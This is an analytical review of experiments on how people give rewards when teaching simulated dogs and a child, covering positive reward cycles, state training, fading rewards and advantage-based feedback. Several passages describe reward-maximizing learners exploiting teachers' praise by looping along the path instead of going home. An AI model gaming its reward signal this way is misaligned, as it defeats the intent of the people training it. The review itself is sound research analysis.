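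The 2015 and 2019 reports of these data both give a figure of 36 people, but they count different things. In the first report, in 2015, Ho and colleagues wrote that 36 of 39 participants had produced a positive cycle, meaning that their slider responses to the six-step loop added up to more than zero. The 2019 article counts people for whom at least one of five loops gave a net reward, according to their own judgments of dogs. The two groups may not contain the same people.

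Ho found no evidence that experience with real dogs helped people avoid these loops. A third of the participants owned a dog and a third had children, but neither predicted how they taught. People with more experience of dogs actually gave slightly more net reward on the six-step loop (r = 0.33, p = 0.04). Ho suggested that the way people use rewards might be innate and unaffected by experience. But with only 39 participants and many comparisons, Ho could easily have missed an effect of experience, and the one correlation found could be due to chance.

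### Physical and verbal labels

The slider in Experiment 1a mixed shocks and biscuits, which are standard reinforcers in animal research, with spoken scolding and praise. If participants thought of the ends of the scale as incentives and the marks in between as messages, a loop made up of both would be hard to interpret.

Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people, as Experiment 1b. Half used a purely physical scale (a shock, a tap, doing nothing, a rub and a biscuit), and the other half used a purely verbal one (a harsh scolding, a scolding, doing nothing, praise and strong praise). The researchers rewrote the preference questions to match these scales and added more combinations, such as two shocks followed by four rubs.

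| Participants with a positive reward cycle | Physical scale (40 people) | Verbal scale (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the loops | 36 | 35 |
| A loop that stays on the path | 28 | 27 |
| A loop through the garden | 27 | 22 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The slider responses themselves differed by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1.

People who could give a dog only rubs and biscuits, the closest the task comes to pure incentives, still rewarded it in ways that a reward-maximizing dog could exploit. Loops therefore do not depend on people being able to use words. The experiment also replicates the main finding of Experiment 1a with twice as many people.

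It is weaker evidence that people treat the two scales identically. On loops through the garden, the gap was 27 to 22, and a study with 40 people in each group could easily miss a real difference of that size. Even if people did use the scales identically, that alone would not show that they mean a biscuit as a message, because they might equally regard praise as a treat, so the argument that they are signaling still depends on the loops.

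### Rewarding any step onto the path

The loops show that most participants did not set up good incentives for a patient, reward-maximizing dog. To find out what they were doing instead, Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 participants of Experiment 1a by how similarly they had responded. They left out the two moves that start from the house, which left a list of 22 numbers for each person. They measured the distance between two people by adding up the differences between their lists, and a computer then grouped the people who were closest together.

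This produced two large groups and some leftovers:

- Fifteen people did roughly what the communication hypothesis predicts, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones.
- Sixteen rewarded any move onto a path tile and punished moves into the garden. Ho and colleagues call this *state training*, because the feedback depends on the kind of tile the dog arrives at.
- Eight people fell into several smaller groups.

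The exact group sizes depend on the method. In 2015, Ho and colleagues had grouped the same people using straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which gives extra weight to a few large disagreements, and found groups of 17, 17 and 5. Both methods give two main styles of about equal size. In the 2015 report, only one participant, among the five outside the two main groups, taught as one would teach a reward-maximizing dog.

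The two main styles differ most clearly over steps back along the path. When a dog on the path turns round and walks away from the house, an action-signaling teacher punishes it, but a state trainer rewards it for still being on the path. The two styles agree about the six-step loop because it never goes backward along the path, so its average of +1.20 cannot distinguish between them.

Neither hypothesis predicted state training. A teacher designing incentives should avoid it, since a dog can earn a reward on every move just by pacing. Suppose a state trainer gives praise worth 0.5 for each step onto the path and a biscuit worth 1 for entering the house. From the last path tile, pacing forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), where γ is the dog's discount factor, and going in is worth 1, so pacing is better for any dog with γ above 0.5. When Fido's owner scolded him for stepping back, he gained from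 looping only if his discount factor was above about 0.83.

State training is also a problem for the communication hypothesis, because walking away from the house is not a correct move. In 2019, Ho and colleagues wrote that state training is consistent with action-signaling in this task, though it might not be in others. They were more cautious in their 2015 report, where they conceded that the model of a learner who reads feedback as right or wrong does not entirely explain state training.

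In the model, an action-signaling learner can learn to stay out of the garden without learning which way the house is. Suppose Fido stands one tile above the start, and his teacher praises him for going up or down and scolds him for going right into the garden. With the same settings as before (β = 2), he assigns a probability of 47% each to going up and going down, and 6% to going right. The same tie arises at the corner of the path. On the last path tile, a biscuit for entering the house outweighs praise for stepping back, and he assigns entering a probability of 71%.

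If Fido breaks each tie at random, he will still get home, but in an average of ten moves instead of four. State training therefore harms this learner less than it harms a patient reward-maximizing one, which would pace forever. But it does not teach the target policy, even to a learner that treats every reward as a signal.

Experiment 1b suggests that people often reward steps in the wrong direction. A loop that stays on the path counts as positive only if the teacher rewards both the step forward and the step back. Across the two scales, 55 of the 80 participants produced such a loop, so they rewarded a dog at least once for walking away from the house. Some may have set the slider only slightly above zero, which was enough to count. Still, few of these people can have marked every move strictly as right or wrong.

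Experiments 1a and 1b therefore support one half of Ho and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than the other. Nearly everyone provided evidence that people do not arrange rewards for a learner that maximizes long-term reward, but the evidence that people use rewards to mark the correct action comes from the 15 people in the action-signaling group, fewer than half of those in Experiment 1a. The state trainers may well have been communicating something too, but it was closer to whether the learner was in a good place than to whether it had made the right move.

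The state trainers may also have misunderstood the task. In the descriptions they wrote before starting, 5 of the 16 did not mention getting the dog to the house. The other 11 did, so Ho and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding does not explain the pattern. But it could still explain part of the pattern, especially since the instructions told participants to keep the dogs on the path and out of the garden, which someone could easily take as the main rules.

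Ho and colleagues offer two other explanations. State trainers may expect a learner to divide the yard into path and garden, as they do themselves. A dog that does so can learn from a few rewards that paths are good and apply this to every path tile. Neither of the formal learners in the last section does this. The trainer then has to convey separately that the house is the place to finish.

Alternatively, state trainers may be teaching in stages, first to stay on the path and later which direction to go. That would be sensible with a real dog, but each dog in this experiment left after a single move, so the trainers never reached the second stage. If this explanation is right, the same people, given a single dog to train throughout, should stop rewarding backward steps once it reliably stays on the path.

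## Experiments in which the learner's behavior is scripted

Every dog in Experiments 1a and 1b left after a single move, so participants had no chance to teach in stages, phase out a reward or lose patience. In their next two experiments, Ho and colleagues gave each participant one dog to train over many rounds, called game days. The researchers had chosen all the dog's moves beforehand, so it seemed to improve on schedule whatever the participant did.

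The script makes people's feedback comparable. If the dog really learned, it would soon behave differently for a generous teacher than for a strict one, and researchers couldn't tell whether later differences in feedback came from the teacher or the dog. With a script, everyone sees the same moves on the same day, so researchers can average feedback across people and track it over time. The drawback is that teachers never see what their rewards would have done. A teacher whose praise would have led a reward-maximizing dog to go in circles still sees the dog appear to learn the task, and so has no reason to change their feedback.

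### Eight days with an improving dog

For Experiment 2a, Ho and colleagues recruited 40 people but lost three people's data to technical problems, leaving 37. The yard and the slider were the same as before. Each day the dog began at the start tile, and the day ended when it reached the house or had made six moves. They told participants that the dog would do the task alone three times at the end, and that a bonus of up to 75 cents depended on how well it did. Everyone got the full bonus.

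The script set the probability that the dog would make a wrong move, called the error rate (ε). The error rate was 1 on the first two days, so every move was wrong. It fell to 0.45 on day 3 and 0.1 on days 4 and 5. On days 6 and 7 the dog walked straight home along the path, and on day 8 it walked the six-step loop through the garden. People seem to have believed that the dog responded to their feedback, since nobody rated it as completely unresponsive.

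On day 8, the dog earned an average total of +0.67 from the loop, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.06. That is well above zero but only a little over half of the +1.20 in Experiment 1a. Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that 24 of the 37 participants gave the loop a positive total.

From day 3 to day 8, the reward for a correct intermediate step fell by about 0.034 a day, but it still averaged about 0.65 on day 8, above the slider's mark for praise. People also gave slightly more for steps closer to the house. In their 2015 report, Ho and colleagues suggested that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

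If so, two perfect days may have been too few for them to finish.

### Seven perfect days

In Experiment 2b, 41 new people trained a dog that followed a longer script. The dog improved over the first four days, performed perfectly from day 5 to day 11, walked the six-step loop on day 12 and relapsed on day 13.

| | Experiment 1a | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect days before the loop | none (24 separate dogs) | 2 | 7 |
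| Average total for the six-step loop | +1.20 | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| People who gave the loop a positive total | 36 of 39 | 24 of 37 | 21 of 41 |
| Average reward for a correct intermediate step on the day of the loop | – | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The confidence interval for the last loop runs from −0.17 to 0.55, so the average is not distinguishable from zero or from a profit worth a full praise. Yet after a week of faultless walks, people were still giving the dog nearly a full praise for each ordinary step along the path.

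People varied widely around the average. Ho reports in the thesis that 17 of the 41 reliably cut their rewards over the perfect days, and only 3 of those stopped rewarding the dog altogether. The 16 with some experience of training dogs reduced their rewards much more consistently than the other 25. That makes sense, because gradually reducing rewards is a standard technique in behavior analysis, the applied discipline that grew out of Skinner's work. But Ho tested many such differences, and not all of them replicated. For example, political conservatives gave the loop far less reward than liberals did in Experiment 2a, but that difference disappeared in Experiment 2b.

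### Could the dog still profit from circling?

Experiment 2b poses a problem for Ho and colleagues, who had said beforehand that their first results would count for less if teachers removed the loops once the dog knew the task. They reply that the six-step loop is only one of many, so other positive reward cycles may remain, and that a teacher who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total reward negative.

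They are probably right that other loops remained. The four-step loop has one fewer correct step and one fewer garden step than the six-step loop. Without the correct step, worth 0.43, the average total falls from +0.19 to −0.24. Removing the garden step also removes a punishment, so the four-step loop had a positive total if people punished a garden step by more than 0.24, about half a scolding. For instance, if people gave −0.55 for each garden step and nothing for the step back onto the path, the six-step loop would total the observed +0.19 and the four-step loop would total +0.31.

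A positive total isn't enough to keep a dog out of the house, though. With these illustrative figures, a dog with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would circle forever, whatever the reward for going in. A dog with γ = 0.9 would stay outside only if the reward for going in was less than about a third of a biscuit. The fading rewards therefore left little risk that a moderately patient reward-maximizing learner would circle the yard instead of going in.

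The other reply is weaker. About half of the participants did bring the loop's total down to zero or below, and on average the total fell, as Ho and colleagues expect when a teacher is designing incentives. However, a correct step earned 0.22 less in Experiment 2b than in 2a, so the loop's three correct steps would lower its total by 0.66, which is more than the actual drop of 0.48. Smaller rewards for correct steps can therefore account for the whole decline, without harsher punishment in the garden.

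Experiment 2b is weaker evidence for the communicative hypothesis than Ho and colleagues suggest when they conclude that both experiments "further support" it. The slowness of the decline is evidence against teachers who carefully manage incentives, since such a teacher could have stopped rewarding ordinary steps days earlier, but the decline itself fits both hypotheses. When the action-signaling dog described earlier stands where three moves are possible, six praises for going up make it 99.5% sure that up is right, and a seventh adds only 0.3 percentage points. A teacher who is signaling therefore has almost nothing left to tell this dog and can stop praising it without doing any harm.

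However, the formal model doesn't predict that the teacher will stop, because it treats a correct step the same way on day 12 as on day 3. In 2015, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their model did not fully explain the fading, and suggested extending it to include what the teacher thinks the learner already knows.

Neither experiment shows whether the state trainers were teaching in stages. Trainers who did so would stop rewarding backward steps along the path, but the six-step loop contains no such steps.

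### What teachers noticed about the dog

A teacher has to notice a learner's progress to adjust rewards to it. After each day, participants rated the dog's ability, and from day 2 they also rated how much it had improved since the day before. Ho and colleagues compared the ability ratings with the dog's true probability of making a correct move, 1 − ε. The average correlation was 0.95 in Experiment 2a and 0.93 in Experiment 2b.

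The script made these high correlations easy to achieve. Someone who rated the dog 0 on the first two days of Experiment 2a and 1 on the next five would get a correlation of 0.94. The ratings show that people noticed the dog go from very bad to good, but not that they tracked each change in between.

People were worse at judging improvement, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. The 2015 report gave 0.85 for the same 37 people in Experiment 2a. The 2019 article averages the correlations differently, but its method would normally raise the figure slightly. Ho and colleagues do not explain why it fell by about half.

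There is some evidence from another task that teachers respond to progress. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people taught social norms to a simulated robot and could either tell it what to do or evaluate what it had done. Their choice depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

Participants may have given smaller rewards over time because they were tired or bored. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that other researchers had also seen teachers reduce their feedback over time, and that fatigue might explain it. The same objection applies to Experiments 2a and 2b, because the slider in this task starts at "doing nothing." A bored participant who dragged it a little less far each day would produce the observed decline.

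### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for teachers who started scolding the dog for a step they had earlier praised. A tired teacher may praise the step less, but has no reason to scold the dog for it.

They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Before starting, each participant learned that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of what that meant:

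- A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles.
- An alright dog avoided the green tiles but took a detour, beginning with a step to the left.
- A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green tiles.

The dog then made three scripted walks, and the participant gave feedback after every step. On the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. On the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared people's feedback on the first step of the third walk, which was the same step to the left in all three groups. The slider ran from −50 to 50, so dividing by 50 converts the figures to the scale that Ho and colleagues used.

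| Behavior on the first two walks | Mean feedback on the detour's first step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog is improving | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright, so the dog is steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good, so the dog is getting worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Only the improving dog earned a reward on average. Its group differed significantly from the steady and worsening groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback *policy-dependent*, because the response to an action depends on how the learner has been behaving.

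The improving group's median is far above its mean, which implies that a sizable minority of its participants punished the step. The mean is only just significantly above zero on a one-sided test. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence than the improving group's positive mean.

MacGlashan and colleagues do not say how many people took part, either in the conference paper or in an earlier version of it. But a test statistic grows with the square root of the number of people, so the reported means, standard deviations and test results imply about 15 people in the improving group, 18 in the steady group and 20 in the worsening group. These numbers are approximate because the tests used ranks instead of the raw values. A total of around 50 people is small for a finding that challenges so many models of human feedback.

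The design also combines two influences, since participants both watched the dog and heard it judged. Someone might be kinder to a dog labeled "bad" without paying much attention to its route. That would still conflict with the idea that feedback depends only on the action, but it would be weaker evidence of how closely teachers follow a learner's policy.

### Rewards for doing better than usual

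MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the *advantage function*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it also chooses its action in s as usual, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the learner takes each action. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the learner's average behavior in that state. The rewards in this calculation measure success at the task, such as reaching the goal quickly, and don't include the teacher's biscuits.

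Suppose the route through the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. Suppose each dog takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, and always finishes the route it starts. For the bad dog, V is 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8, so the detour's advantage is 6 − 0.8 = 5.2.

| Dog's usual route | V | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest permitted route |
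|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green tiles | 0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| Detour | 5.9 | +0.1 | +4.1 |
| Shortest permitted route | 9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |

In the last column, the reward for the right choice fades as the dog gets better, because the choice becomes less of an improvement on its usual behavior. The advantage falls from 9.2 to 4.1 and then 0.7, and it is exactly zero for a dog that always takes the shortest permitted route. In the detour's column, the advantage is positive for a dog that usually walks on the green tiles but negative for one that usually does better than the detour.

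A teacher who followed the advantage function would teach much as Skinner advised. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behavior analysts recommend both patterns, and they built a learning program, COACH, to use them.

The measured feedback only partly matches the advantage function. A dog that has always taken the detour is doing no better or worse than usual when it takes it again, so the function predicts feedback of about zero from the steady group. Their mean was −18.3, significantly below zero and the lowest of the three groups. The function predicts the most negative feedback for the worsening dog instead. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the steady group had already watched the dog take the same poor step twice, perhaps ignoring a scolding each time, and had lost patience.

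The fading rewards in Experiments 2a and 2b don't exactly fit the advantage function either. It correctly predicts that rewards will fall as the dog improves, but it also predicts no reward for a dog that has become perfect. After seven perfect days, people still gave 0.43 for a correct step, and only three people had stopped rewarding the dog. They behaved as if a correct step deserved some reward for being correct, and more if it was unexpected.

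### Why a fixed label does not fit

Under the action-signaling model, feedback does not depend on how the learner has been behaving. Because MacGlashan and colleagues asked for the fastest permitted route, the first step of the detour was wrong, and a teacher who only labels actions should punish it in every dog. This prediction held on average for the alright and good dogs but failed for the bad dog, whose teachers tended to reward the step, which was wrong but better than the dog's usual behavior.

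A learner that takes feedback as a fixed label would misread these teachers. Suppose a poorly performing dog takes the detour and gets praise (+0.5), which it counts as evidence that the detour is right. Weeks later the dog has improved, and its teacher scolds it for the same detour (−0.5). The dog counts this as equally strong evidence that the detour is wrong. Both pieces of feedback were sensible, but they cancel exactly, so the dog has learned nothing about the detour. If the teacher had praised the detour five times early on, it would take five scoldings to get the dog back to neutral.

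Each participant trained only one dog, so no teacher in the study reversed a judgment like this. The change of sign is a difference between groups of people, and it is an inference that one person would make the same change as a dog improved. Feedback might also still label actions as correct or incorrect if the teacher of a bad dog has an easier target in mind, such as keeping off the green tiles, and raises it later. The detour would then be correct under the first target and incorrect under the second. But a learner would have to work out which target currently applies, and the action-signaling learner can't do this because it assumes that the target policy stays the same.

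Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, found a similar effect in an object-search task. They asked 243 people to help a learner find one target among 64 objects, which differed in six features such as shape, color and pattern. The target was worth 100 points and every other object 1 point. Participants could help only by rating each of the learner's choices on a five-point scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2). The learner's choices followed a script.

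The learner's first choice had nothing in common with the target. Its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and color. On the fourth trial, the learner again chose an object with two correct features, but which two depended on the group:

| Correct features on the fourth trial | What the learner kept from the third trial | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and pattern | Shape, correct twice already | −0.27 |
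| Color and pattern | Color, correct once already | −0.93 |
| Tone and pattern | Nothing | −1.32 |

All three choices were wrong, equally far from the target and worth one point each. Neither a fixed label nor a simple measure of closeness to the target can explain why people rated them so differently. Rewarding improvement doesn't explain it either, at least if improvement means getting more features right, because all three learners had two right both before and now.

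Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers were trying to establish common ground. On this view, the teacher wants to be sure the learner has understood one thing before moving on to the next, and so objects most strongly when the learner abandons everything they had agreed on. A teacher who only wanted to convey as much information as possible would instead have rated the third learner highest, since it had just found two new correct features.

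The script allows a simpler explanation. The learner always found shape and color first, and Sarin and Cushman acknowledge that these features may be more noticeable than pattern and tone. Some teachers might have marked the third learner down because they overlooked what it had got right.

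## Experiments in which the learner responds to the feedback

In Experiments 1 and 2, teachers could not see how a learner would respond to their rewards. The results could mean that people use rewards as messages, or that they use them as incentives but are bad at designing them.

In Experiment 3, Ho and colleagues had people teach learners that actually learned from the feedback. This is the hardest test of the communication hypothesis, because the teacher can now see the mistake. A dog that walks up to the door, turns round and comes back along the path is plainly not going home, and the teacher can easily fix this by no longer praising ordinary steps. The researchers reasoned that a teacher who was managing incentives would remove such a loop once the learner began to exploit it.

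### Six learners and three studies

Each participant taught the learner for ten game days. Each day began at the start tile and ended when the learner reached the house or had made ten moves. Because people had mostly used the marked points on the slider, the researchers replaced it with five buttons: shock, scold, do nothing, praise and biscuit. They told participants that a bonus depended on how well the learner did alone after the teaching ended, which gave them a reason to care whether it ever entered the house.

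The same animated dog could be running any of six programs.

| Learner | What it keeps track of | What it assumes before any feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, neutral | A value for each move | Every move is worth 0 |
| Model-free, optimistic | A value for each move | Every move is worth 3.5 |
| Model-based, neutral | A map of the yard and the reward for each move | Every move earns 0 |
| Model-based, optimistic | A map of the yard and the reward for each move | Every move earns 1, as much as a biscuit |
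| Action-signaling, uniform prior | The probability of each possible target policy | All 2,592 policies are equally likely |
| Action-signaling, state-reward prior | The probability of each possible target policy | Only 398 policies are possible, those that make sense if each tile is good, bad or neutral to stand on |

In Experiment 3a, the dog made the move it currently rated highest 80% of the time and a different move at random the other 20%. In Experiment 3b, it always made the move it rated highest. Experiment 3c repeated 3a with a four-year-old boy, Alex, in place of the dog. Each study had 180 participants, about 30 for each learner.

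The starting values matter because they determine how much a learner explores. A neutral learner expects no gain from untried moves, so it tends to repeat whatever has been rewarded. An optimistic learner expects high rewards from untried moves and keeps trying them until the rewards turn out to be lower than it expected. Suppose an optimistic model-free dog enters the house and gets a biscuit, the largest reward its teacher can give. Each new experience counts for 90% of the dog's revised estimate, so the value of going in drops from 3.5 to 1.25 (0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 1). The other two moves from that tile are still valued at 3.5, so next time the dog tries one of those instead of going in.

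A model-based dog can go wrong even sooner. If a neutral one steps up from the start and earns praise, it then expects 0.45 from that move and nothing from any other. The best plan on its map is to step back down and go up again, so it turns round after a single praise. If its teacher scolds the step back, the dog looks for another way to the start, through flowerbeds it has not yet tried. A neutral model-free dog with the same first praise has no map, so it cannot plan a return. It values all its moves from the second tile equally and picks one at random.

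### Teachers with a fixed rule

Before drawing conclusions about people, the researchers checked that somebody could teach these learners in ten short days. For each learner in Experiment 3a, they simulated 1,000 teachers who followed one of two fixed rules.

The incentive rule gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, a moderate punishment for entering the garden or walking backward, and nothing for ordinary steps forward. Every learner eventually learned the target policy from it. The neutral learners were faster than the optimistic ones, and the model-based learners were usually faster than the model-free ones.

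The action-signaling learners also succeeded, even though they learn nothing when they receive no feedback. They could learn by elimination because this rule punishes every wrong move from a path tile.

Under the signaling rule, which Fido's owner used earlier, every correct step earned a reward and every wrong one a punishment. It worked mainly for the action-signaling learners. Of the other four learners, the neutral model-free one did noticeably better than the rest.

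Ho and colleagues do not give the discount factor, γ, of their reward-maximizing learners. But under these rewards, Fido preferred looping to going home only when γ was above about 0.83, so the learners that failed presumably had a γ at least that high.

The simulations show that the task could be taught from the starting values the researchers chose, so people's failures with reward-maximizing learners cannot simply be due to an impossible task. But the researchers report simulations only for learners that sometimes move at random, and it is unclear whether any teacher could have trained every non-exploring dog in Experiment 3b in time.

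In the simulations, action-signaling learners can learn from either rule, so a person who teaches one of these learners successfully might be signaling or setting incentives. Failures with the reward-maximizing learners are more informative.

### On the path but not in the house

People could teach all six learners to keep to the path. Over the last four days of Experiment 3a, the researchers detected no difference between the groups in how much time the dog spent there, and the same was true of Alex in 3c. In Experiment 3b, the action-signaling dogs were on the path almost all the time, and the odds of the reward-maximizing dogs being on it were about 27 to 1.

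The groups differed in whether the learner finished. The researchers counted a day as a success if the dog got home in fewer than seven moves, which in this yard means four or six. This allows one wrong move, which an exploring dog needs because, even with a perfect policy, it would walk the path without a random move on only 41% of days (0.8⁴). It would get home within six moves on roughly 80%.

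By this measure, people did better with action-signaling learners in all three studies. In plots of moves per day, these learners' walks clearly shortened over the ten days, while many reward-maximizing learners kept using up their moves. Results in Experiment 3a were similar with cutoffs of five and nine moves.

The researchers report the difference as logistic regression coefficients, which are hard to picture. In Experiment 3a, the coefficient for action-signaling over reward-maximizing learners started at 0.35 and grew by 0.07 a day. They do not say how they coded the groups, but the standard errors suggest a particular scheme. If they used it, a typical participant's chance of success on the last day was about 60% with an action-signaling dog and about 25% with a reward-maximizing one. For Alex, the same calculation gives about 67% and just under 20%.

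The coefficients for Experiment 3b are several times larger and do not convert into sensible percentages. A dog that never moves at random tends to succeed every day or fail every day, which inflates the estimates. Ho's master's thesis is a better guide. It reports an earlier version of this study, with lower starting values for the optimistic learners, and gives the number of teachers whose dog walked home in exactly four moves on at least one day.

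| Learner, none exploring at random | Teachers with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Action-signaling, uniform prior | 31 of 31 |
| Action-signaling, state-reward prior | 26 of 28 |
| Model-free, neutral | 26 of 30 |
| Model-based, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Model-based, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Model-free, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

Altogether, 57 of 59 people had at least one perfect day with an action-signaling dog, compared with 59 of 115 with a reward-maximizing one. This is a lenient standard, since a dog may get home once and then go back to collecting praise. Still, the 2019 article's statement that people in Experiment 3a "were unable to teach the complete task" to any reward-maximizing learner is too strong if it means that nobody succeeded. The groups failed on average, and some groups did much worse than others.

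The failures happened at the last step, from the path into the house. In an earlier version of Experiment 3a, which also appears in the thesis, action-signaling dogs ended up entering the house from the last path tile about 80% of the time, the most their random moves allowed. Model-free dogs entered about half the time, and entering never became the dominant choice for model-based dogs. Some dogs stepped back along the path and forward again. Others went down into the flowerbeds and then left onto the path, which is how Fido began his four-step loop.

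### Why good maximizers made bad pupils

Ho and colleagues concluded that the better a learner was at maximizing reward, the worse people were at teaching it. In Experiment 3a, people had more success teaching model-free learners than model-based ones, and neutral learners than optimistic ones.

The neutral model-free dog shows why. Suppose it happens to walk home early on and receives three praises and a biscuit. Those moves now have positive values and the untried ones are still at zero, so it walks home again. A loop through the garden might earn it more, but it has no model for working that out, and its neutral starting values don't encourage it to explore. Its teacher sees a well-trained dog, although the dog may be earning less reward than it could. An optimistic learner is more likely to find the loop by chance, and a model-based learner can work it out from rewards it has already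 received for the separate steps.

This suggests that people were not designing incentives. If they had been, the learners best at following incentives should have been the easiest to teach, as they were for the simulated incentive teachers when the learner had a map.

The optimistic model-free dog in the thesis is an exception to this pattern. It was the hardest learner to teach, though it is not the most capable maximizer. Its initial value estimates are so high for every move that it needs many lower-than-expected results before they become informative, and it had at most 100 moves. It may have failed because it ran out of time, regardless of what its teacher did.

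In Experiment 3c, the model-based learners started behind the model-free ones but improved faster, and the fitted lines cross at about day six. The article's statement that people were less successful with model-based learners in that study is based on a coefficient that describes the start of training.

Of the two action-signaling learners, people generally did better with the one that began with no preference among policies. The other assumes that the teacher cares about where it stands, so when it is praised for stepping onto a path tile, it infers that the tile itself is a good place to be. It then has to learn that only the house matters. A state trainer, who praises every step onto the path in either direction, would strengthen the mistaken inference.

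None of the reward-maximizing learners was myopic, and people might have taught a myopic one as easily as they taught the action-signaling learners. Experiment 3 therefore shows that people's rewards do not suit reward-maximizers that consider future rewards, but not whether people expect learners to interpret rewards as messages or only expect them to be myopic.

### Did teachers change course?

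To see whether teachers adapted, the researchers tracked the rewards teachers gave for the three intermediate actions. If the teachers of reward-maximizing learners had noticed that the learners were exploiting these rewards, those teachers should have reduced the rewards more than the teachers of action-signaling learners did.

| | Exploring dog (3a) | Non-exploring dog (3b) | Exploring child (3c) |
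|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward per day | −0.009 | −0.027 | −0.010 |
| Overall difference between action-signaling and reward-maximizing groups | None detected | None detected | None detected |
| Other differences between learners | Model-based received about 0.05 more than model-free | Reward-maximizing received slightly more for later steps | None detected |

They did not. In none of the three studies did the daily trend differ detectably between learners.

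In their discussion, Ho and colleagues write that people gave more rewards to reward-maximizing learners in Experiments 3a and 3b. Their tables do not support this as a general statement. In 3a, the difference between action-signaling and reward-maximizing learners was 0.002 and not significant (p = 0.86). The significant difference was between model-based and model-free reward-maximizing learners. The next sentence of the discussion compares the favored learners with model-free ones, so the researchers may have meant to write "model-based". In 3b, people gave extra reward only for steps nearer the house, and it came to a few hundredths of a point on a scale where praise is worth 0.5.

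Even these small differences may reflect people rewarding improvement rather than persisting with a failing strategy. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people reward a step more readily when it improves on what the dog has been doing. Reward-maximizing dogs got home less often, so a correct step close to the house may have looked like an improvement.

Teachers may also have adapted to their dogs more than the failure to find a difference between groups suggests. Rewards fell in every study, and fell about three times as fast in 3b as in 3a. Over ten days, the decline in 3b was roughly 0.24, or half a praise. Teachers of action-signaling dogs had good reason to cut back because their dogs soon knew the way, and people in Experiments 2a and 2b had done the same with a scripted dog. Teachers of reward-maximizing dogs may have cut back by a similar amount because their dogs were chasing praise,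 in which case a test comparing the two trends would find no difference.

Ho's thesis has evidence that some people did this. In its version of Experiment 3b, some teachers wrote afterwards that they had realized the dog was trying to get more rewards and had changed the size of their rewards in response. Ho then took all the teachers whose dogs had at least one perfect day and aligned their feedback to the first such day. Those teaching reward-maximizing dogs had reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps. On the left-hand tiles, the reduction was large enough, on average, to remove the profitable loops.

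That analysis includes only people who succeeded, and succeeding with a patient reward-maximizer is difficult while the loops remain. The analysis would therefore probably show falling rewards whether teachers had understood the dog, grown tired or got lucky. The written comments are better evidence because they give a reason. Ho concluded that people switch strategies when a dog's behavior includes no random moves, but otherwise stick to their usual one. But the 2019 article says that people did not adapt even in Experiment 3b, and it does not discuss the comments.

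The two accounts are compatible if only a small minority of teachers adapted. If a third of them had switched entirely from praise to silence, the average decline would probably have been steeper, but a switch by three or four people in each group of 30 could easily have gone unnoticed. In the thesis, people who said they would take a 15% chance of a million dollars over a certain $500 were more likely to succeed with reward-maximizing dogs. Ho took this as a sign that switching requires deliberate thought, but it is weak evidence because Ho tested many individual differences.

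The thesis also has evidence about the suggestion that state trainers teach in stages and later stop rewarding backward steps. In the early version of Experiment 3a, average feedback for moves from each path tile, including backward moves, stayed fairly level throughout. This is some evidence against the suggestion, though an average across all teachers could hide a change among the state trainers.

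### A dog or a child

Ho and colleagues had deliberately chosen a learner that people would not consider sophisticated, and Experiment 3c tested whether that choice mattered. The learner, Alex, liked playing in mud and tracked it through the house. Participants had to teach him to walk to the bathroom on the wood floor and keep off the white carpet. The layout and the six programs were the same as in 3a, but the feedback buttons now ranged from harsh scolding to high praise, with no shocks or biscuits.

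The results resembled those for the exploring dog. People taught Alex to stay on the wood floor whichever program controlled him, but they were more likely to get him to the bathroom when he was an action-signaling learner. Their rewards for intermediate steps did not differ detectably between programs. They started out slightly more generous than the dog trainers, giving about 0.71 for the first step compared with 0.63, but "high praise" and "a biscuit" may not mean the same thing to people even though both count as 1.

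People did not treat Alex and the dog very differently, which suggests that they signal out of a general habit, not only when they consider the learner clever enough to understand. But the comparison is imperfect, because the learner, the story and the feedback options all differed between the two studies, and the researchers did not test the studies against each other.

### What ten short days and five buttons can show

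A short task with coarse feedback can show that teachers respond to a learner. Sarin and Cushman used a five-point scale and found differences by the fourth trial. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a corridor task with at most 40 moves per dog and found that the order of people's feedback mattered. When each person's responses to the same move were shuffled, no simulated learner acquired the target policy.

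But reacting to a learner's last few moves is easier than working out its goal. A teacher in Experiment 3 had to notice that the dog kept turning back, decide that this was not a mistake, and realize that her praise was the cause. In 3a and 3c, one move in five was random, so a dog might have turned away from the door by chance. This could explain why the signs of adaptation come from dogs that never moved at random.

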